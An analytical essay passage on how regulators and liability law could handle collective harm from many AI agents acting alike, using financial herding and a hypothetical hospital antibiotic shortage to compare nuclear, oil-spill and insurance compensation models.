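Financial authorities take collective harm from AI seriously, but so far they have mostly studied it. In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen when many agents react to similar information. Agents could, for instance, move deposits so quickly that banks and regulators would have little time to respond. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), such problems could arise even if each system worked as intended. The committee also said it was unclear who would be liable and who would compensate victims.

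Regulators have some reason not to rush. Business Quarter reports a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 46% of full respondents had agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The committee judged that the most important parts of the financial system still made limited use of agents, and asked for safeguards to develop as agents gain authority.

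The Bank is also running experiments with the Bank for International Settlements. In their Project Logos, AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on herding, where many traders make the same move at once. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports that by October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on finance. Such a test would be the closest thing yet to a joint exercise for agents.

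The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible use of AI. According to Business Quarter, they cover subjects including management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These practices are useful, but a firm could manage its own AI well and still sell at the same moment as everyone else.

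Binding rules may follow. In June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden signalled for the first time that agents might need their own regulation, according to teiss' *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*. She said existing frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents and that having a person approve every action was probably unrealistic.

### Staff and pay

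Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office employed 125 people in late 2025, against a target of 140. Many of them don't enforce the AI Act, because the office also has units for subjects such as robotics. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act altogether. METR, an organisation whose much narrower job is mainly to evaluate the risks of advanced AI agents, had 30 staff. The 2026 amendments have since added to the AI Office's work by putting it in charge of more AI systems.

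Pay makes it hard to hire more specialists. Gardhouse and colleagues compare base salaries for senior technical jobs:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---:|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000 |

Some jobs at the companies pay over $724,000, and none of these figures include shares. The AI Office can't match that, and the top of its pay range is below even the bottom of the UK institute's. The institute also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Office has no clear plan for getting the computing power it needs. However, the institute is a research body, not a regulator, so it could discover that ten agents crowd together but couldn't order anyone to change them.

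Matching the institute would cost relatively little. Two hundred specialists at the top of its pay range would earn $35 million a year, less than a quarter of the 2026 budget for the US stock market's audit trail. The European Commission's rigid employment rules may be a bigger obstacle than money. Gardhouse and colleagues describe slow recruitment and pressure to balance the number of staff from different member states.

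Even if Brussels had more AI specialists, they might not notice a shortage of one antibiotic. A medicines agency is more likely to notice it, but may have nobody who can test an AI agent. It would probably need to borrow specialists from a body like the UK institute.

### Why regulators may fail to act

Regulators seldom pay damages for their failures. UK law protects the Bank of England from damages claims over its supervision unless it acts in bad faith, which is very hard to prove. After the bank BCCI collapsed in a huge fraud in 1991, its liquidators sued the Bank of England in 1993 and abandoned the case in 2005. The tenth hospital shouldn't expect compensation from an agency that overlooked the shortage.

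Officials also have reasons to wait. Companies immediately complain about the cost of a new rule, while nobody notices a shortage it prevented. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. Breeden rejected the accusation in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026).

Delay does more harm when the technology changes quickly. Breeden said in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech to central bankers, that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every four months in 2024, and that progress might have sped up since. Even at the 2024 rate, that length would double six times during the two years it might take to write a rule, so agents could complete tasks 64 times as long by the time the rule arrived.

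Regulators can also become too close to the companies they supervise, a problem known as capture. An official who could double their salary by joining an AI company may hesitate to annoy it. Gardhouse and colleagues report that when experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, critics objected that several leading US developers had privileged access and too much influence over the final text.

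Even a well-established supervisor faces pressure to relax its rules. The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* reports that the Bank announced the first cut in UK banks' capital requirements since the 2008 crisis while warning that risks had risen. The Bank judged that banks had plenty of capital, and the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk* explains that it wanted to encourage lending, so the cut doesn't prove regulatory capture. But a regulator that must also support economic growth may struggle to keep a costly precaution in place through years when nothing goes wrong.

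National regulators also have limited power abroad. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to follow similar strategies in several countries' bond markets. Their selling apparently contributed to a rise in French government borrowing costs. The Bank can monitor this, but it can't set the rules for every fund or market involved. Cooperation can work, though. Reid and colleagues point out that a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine even though it involves two national regulators, because both follow a shared international framework.

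The best reply to all these objections is that only a public authority can compel rivals to hand over data. Model developers protect their customers' information, platforms compete with each other, and hospitals that pooled their orders voluntarily might worry about competition law. A regulator can demand the figures from all of them, keep each company's data confidential and publish only the total. It can also bind companies that would stay out of a voluntary scheme, as Meta did when it refused to sign the Code of Practice. With everyone's data, a regulator may be more useful than any single company, even if it acts more slowly.

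### What falls to the state by default

Reid and colleagues list four gaps that no deploying organisation can close, and that voluntary groups sometimes can't close either. They don't recommend particular laws, so the remedies below are suggestions based on their analysis.

| Gap | Why companies leave it open | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can issue and cancel identities for all agents | No company has authority over everyone else's agents | Fund an identity service and require deployers to use it |
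| Nobody can stop a failure that spreads across platforms | Each operator controls only its own platform and may fear lawsuits | Order a pause and protect operators that obey |
| Companies don't share what they learn from incidents | Admitting a failure can damage their reputation | Require confidential reports and publish the patterns |
| Some harms have no decisive contributor | There is no single party for the victim to sue | Set rules for the whole market and decide in advance who pays |

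The state doesn't have to do all of this work. For identities, Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body could use government funding to bring companies together. An industry group could also collect incident reports if the law required companies to send them. But it couldn't force an unwilling company to reveal its data, or give a platform legal protection for stopping its customers' orders.

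Reid and colleagues describe possible ways to monitor agents on the open internet, such as combining partial data from many organisations, but these methods are at an early stage and nobody has settled who would run them. A regulator could at least require the larger deployers to take part, though it would still miss agents whose owners it can't identify.

Reid and colleagues also warn that shared identity systems, pauses and monitoring are cheaper to build while these markets are still forming, and may be impossible to add once agents operate on a large scale. Governments therefore have good reason to start building them before the first serious shortage.

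## How can responsibility be divided without gaps?

Someone needs to compensate the tenth hospital's patients, but the parties at each of the four layers can argue that someone else should do it. Lawmakers faced similar disputes over nuclear power, oil tankers and cars, and mostly settled them in advance by deciding who pays first, up to what amount, and who pays after that.

### Channelling claims to one party

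A reactor leak might be the fault of the operator, the firm that designed a valve or the firm that welded it. Under the Paris Convention, a treaty mainly among western European countries, victims don't have to find out which. They claim from the operator, which is liable even if it was careful, and they can't sue its suppliers. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator can recover money only from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it or from a person who caused the damage on purpose.

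*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists three tiers of funding: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from a group of governments. No major accident has tested these tiers.

In the US, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 lets victims sue suppliers too, but the operator's insurance covers whoever is liable. The plant's own insurer pays roughly the first $500 million. After that, the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of around $16 billion. The Act caps liability at the amount of insurance available to the industry, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025).

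After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US insurers gave evacuated families money within days and eventually spent about $71 million, including legal costs. The nuclear industry also set up a body to inspect its members' plants. Regulators tightened their rules at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the US insurance system improved safety.

Japan also channelled claims to the operator, but without a cap. Channelling makes it clear whom victims should claim from, but doesn't ensure that the operator can pay. The operator of the Fukushima plant had financial cover of ¥120 billion at the time of the 2011 disaster, and compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than eighty times as much. The company could pay only because the government supported it.

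Placing all liability on one party can also weaken other parties' incentives. Gabison and Xian point out that if only the agent that delegates the work is liable, nobody has a reason to improve the agents working under it. The same objection applies to Srinivasan's presumption against the developer of that agent, unless the developer can recover what it pays from whoever was at fault.

### A fund paid for by the industry

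When a tanker spills oil, the shipowner pays first, even if it wasn't careless. An international convention caps the amount according to the ship's size and requires owners of larger tankers to carry insurance. Victims can claim directly from the insurer. If the money runs out, or the owner can't pay, an international fund covers the rest, up to a total of about $280 million. A supplementary fund raises that limit to about $1 billion in countries that have joined it.

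Oil companies and other large importers pay for these funds. Any organisation that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year owes a levy on each tonne, and the funds can collect more after an expensive spill. The funds can therefore pay for a spill even if the shipowner disappears.

The funds have paid many claims in full, but not all. After the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, only €171.5 million was available, and the fund at first paid 15% of each accepted claim. Spanish courts later put the damage at more than €1.5 billion.

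Large spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. The funds probably contributed little to the decline, since an importer pays the same levy per tonne whether it hires a good ship or a bad one. Double hulls and stricter inspections are better explanations. A levy on every box of antibiotics would have the same weakness.

### Compulsory insurance

Massachusetts became the first US state to require car insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire later followed, as Allen (2026) recounts in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. The driver's insurer pays first, up to the policy's limit, which can be as low as $25,000 per injured person in many states. Insurers set premiums according to risk. In the UK, a levy on all motor insurers pays people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers, which is a useful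 precedent for compensating people harmed by agents whose owners nobody can identify.

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites strong evidence of this among drivers. But it also cites a study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in exchange for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer while monitored.

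Whether insurance against hacking has improved security is disputed. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that it did, because insurers asked detailed questions and charged careful firms less. But Allen describes a study by Schwarcz and Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price, enforced their requirements inconsistently and reimbursed ransoms, arguably financing more attacks. Insurers also couldn't see much of what their customers actually did. Insurance for AI agents would probably fail in the same way if insurers relied on questionnaires.

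### Protection in return for data and safeguards

US pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year with a system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details, and people who report get some protection from penalties. Allen proposes a similar database for AI incidents, with a separate legal duty to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The aviation system gives regulators information they would not otherwise get, but it does not compensate victims.

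The SAFETY Act of 2002 goes further by limiting the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology to the amount of insurance the US government makes them carry. The insurer pays first, and victims may get nothing above the cap. Courts have barely tested this limit. The hotel company MGM invoked the Act after the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, but settled with victims for up to $800 million.

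Gabison and Xian note that a platform's liability may depend on how much control it exercises over agents, which could reward an operator for controlling them less. A law could correct this incentive by protecting operators from liability only if they add up orders, limit them during a warning and share the figures.

### Proposals for AI

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes adapting the nuclear model. Only the developers of the most advanced AI models would be liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. They would be liable up to a cap, even if they had been careful, and would have to carry insurance. Allen reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also wants compulsory insurance on the nuclear model.

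In the later article, Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, but would not let a developer meet the requirement just by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout has a commercial interest, working for a company that insures AI, but the reasoning is sound. An insurer that covers a few large developers can afford to inspect them closely, and there is less to gain from legal tactics when liability is clear.

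Allen doubts that the nuclear model will transfer easily to AI. The US has about a hundred reactors in known places under one regulator, while tens of thousands of organisations use AI models. Allen prefers a government backstop, like the one for terrorism insurance, that would pay only after a catastrophe had cost the industry a set amount.

These plans are for catastrophes, and a $100,000 antibiotic shortage would be far too small to qualify. Tomašev and colleagues expect blame for collective decisions to be hard to assign, so they propose an insurance pool for markets of agents, which would suit this case better. Forfeited deposits could help fund the pool, but it would need another source of money for harm caused by compliant agents.

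Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). This could help patients, who have no contract with the developer, but it would not give them a fund to claim from.

### Will insurers cover agents?

Many insurers are preparing to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that remove generative AI from business liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, so a hospital with that clause might need other cover for patients harmed by its agent's order. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. In July, the organisation that writes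 the standard clauses confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

Collective harm is especially hard to insure. Insurers normally rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but a fault in one model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that two narrower exclusions are under discussion. One would exclude losses that a single model or platform causes at many organisations, and the other would exclude costly decisions by an agent that worked as designed. The antibiotic shortage comes close to fitting the two combined.

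Insurers have not retreated completely. According to Claims Journal, most are clarifying their existing policies instead of adding exclusions, and Allen notes that AIG obtained the right to use an exclusion but has no current plans to use it. Specialist insurers offer up to $50 million in coverage per customer. The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey, whom Allen cites, think that fears that the risks can't be insured are exaggerated and that a market will develop as it did for hacking.

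The start-up Harbor wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad decisions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such an insurer could see the shortage forming only if it covered most of the ten hospitals.

### Four owners for one shortage

Suppose the ten agents order fifteen minutes apart, with the sixth ordering at 11:00 and the tenth at noon. After the sixth order, the wholesaler has promised 900 boxes and has 400 left, exactly what the other four hospitals would usually order in total. If nobody steps in, patients at the tenth hospital will suffer $100,000 of harm. The table shows what happens if the law makes one layer alone responsible for preventing the harm, watching for it and paying for it.

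| Owner | What it knows at 11:00 | What it could do | Who compensates patients | How it would pass on the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Three orders, if it supplies every second hospital | Change its model, but too late to prevent the shortage | The developer, from its own funds or insurance | Higher prices, or contracts that make hospitals reimburse it |
| Deployer (the tenth hospital) | The warning and its own planned order | Order early, or ask other hospitals for boxes | The hospital, from its budget or insurance | A claim against its software supplier |
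| Platform operator | All six orders and the remaining stock | Limit the last four orders to 100 boxes each | The operator, until its money runs out | Higher commission, or terms that make hospitals pay |
| Regulator | The warning and the last reported stock | Order a limit, if it learns of the orders in time | Taxpayers | Taxes, or a levy on medicine sales |

Even if the developer could change its model instantly, only two of its five hospitals would not yet have ordered. Cutting their orders to 100 boxes each would reduce total orders to 1,400, and the tenth hospital would get 50 boxes. If the developer had made the change months earlier, total orders would have been 1,250 and no hospital would have gone short.

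If the tenth hospital ordered at 11:01, it would get its boxes and another hospital would go short. Borrowing would work better, because the first eight hospitals will each have 50 spare boxes that week. Any two of them could supply the tenth, but it doesn't know which hospitals have them. It probably couldn't recover much from its supplier either. Allen reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap the company's liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the hospital's supplier had a similar clause and charged $1,000 a month, the hospital could recover at most $12,000.

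Only the platform operator both knows enough at 11:00 and can act in time. But it earns only $20,800 a year from the antibiotic. To recover $100,000 from this product over five years, it would have to add about 38 cents a box to its 40-cent commission.

### A combined design

The operator could act first without having to pay for everything. One possible set of rules is:

- During a warning, the operator limits large orders before stock runs short and sends the running total to the medicines agency.
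- Patients make one claim, to the operator's insurer. It pays the first $25,000 itself and collects the rest from a fund.
- The fund charges hospitals afterwards, in proportion to the extra boxes each ordered all at once. If nobody ordered extra, all hospitals pay according to their usual purchases.
- An operator that kept to its duties owes nothing above $25,000. One that didn't owes the whole loss.
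- Developers test many copies of their models together. The fund can recover money from a developer that didn't, or from a hospital whose agent broke a rule.
- The government pays if losses exceed the fund's limit.

If the limit works at 11:00, the last four hospitals get 100 boxes each and nobody needs compensation. If it fails and the original shortage occurs, the patients can file their claims in one place, and each hospital later pays $7,500.

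The charge also gives hospitals a reason to order in stages when the stock is unknown. If four hospitals in the earlier cost example order everything at once, there is a 40% chance of a shortage, and each would owe $18,750 if one occurred. Each hospital's expected payment is therefore $7,500. This amount is the same however many hospitals order everything at once, and it is more than the $4,000 cost of ordering in stages.

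### Each layer waits for another

The operator and the hospitals might each hope that the other will act. If the operator's control from the cost example stops 70% of shortages, a hospital that orders everything at once expects to pay only $2,250, so ordering in stages is no longer worth the $4,000 it costs. Likewise, if all the hospitals order in stages, the operator doesn't need the control. But if the operator and the hospitals all wait for each other, a shortage is practically certain.

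The combined design avoids this by requiring the operator to go first and making it liable for the whole loss if it doesn't. The total cost is $45,000, which is $5,000 more than if all ten hospitals ordered in stages. The extra $5,000 seems a reasonable price for not having to guess what everyone else will do.

The US administration's preference for lawsuits over new rules gives companies more reason to wait. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents show whether developers or the businesses using their models must pay.

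### The paying party cannot pay

A small operator might go bankrupt or fail to find insurance, especially if insurers adopt the exclusions they discussed in 2026. The fund would then have to pay the full $100,000, and each hospital's share would rise to $10,000. The fund could also sell the operator insurance, as long as it checked that the operator limited orders.

Many shortages at once could cost more than the fund can cover. Suppose agents across the country react to the same warning and cause 100 shortages like this one, for a total loss of $10 million. The operators' insurers owe $2.5 million and the fund owes $7.5 million, but the fund can raise only $5 million. Without government help, patients would get 75% of what they were owed. The law should therefore commit the government in advance to paying the rest, since patients may be unable to wait while politicians argue about it.

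### Contracts push liability onto the weakest party

The operator could accept its legal duty and then make every hospital sign a contract promising to reimburse it. Large hospitals might refuse, but small ones might have to sign because they have no other platform to use. Allen describes this pattern in AI contracts generally, where the remaining risk falls on small businesses and consumers. The Paris Convention's exception for contracts would allow such clauses here, so the combined design needs a rule that voids them.

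The law can't stop the operator from raising its prices. If there is one warning a year, the $15,000 control and the expected cost of the operator's share come to $22,500, or about 43 cents a box. Passing this on would more than double the operator's commission but add only about 2% to the $20 price of a box. A small hospital would pay more per box, but it wouldn't have to pay the whole $100,000.
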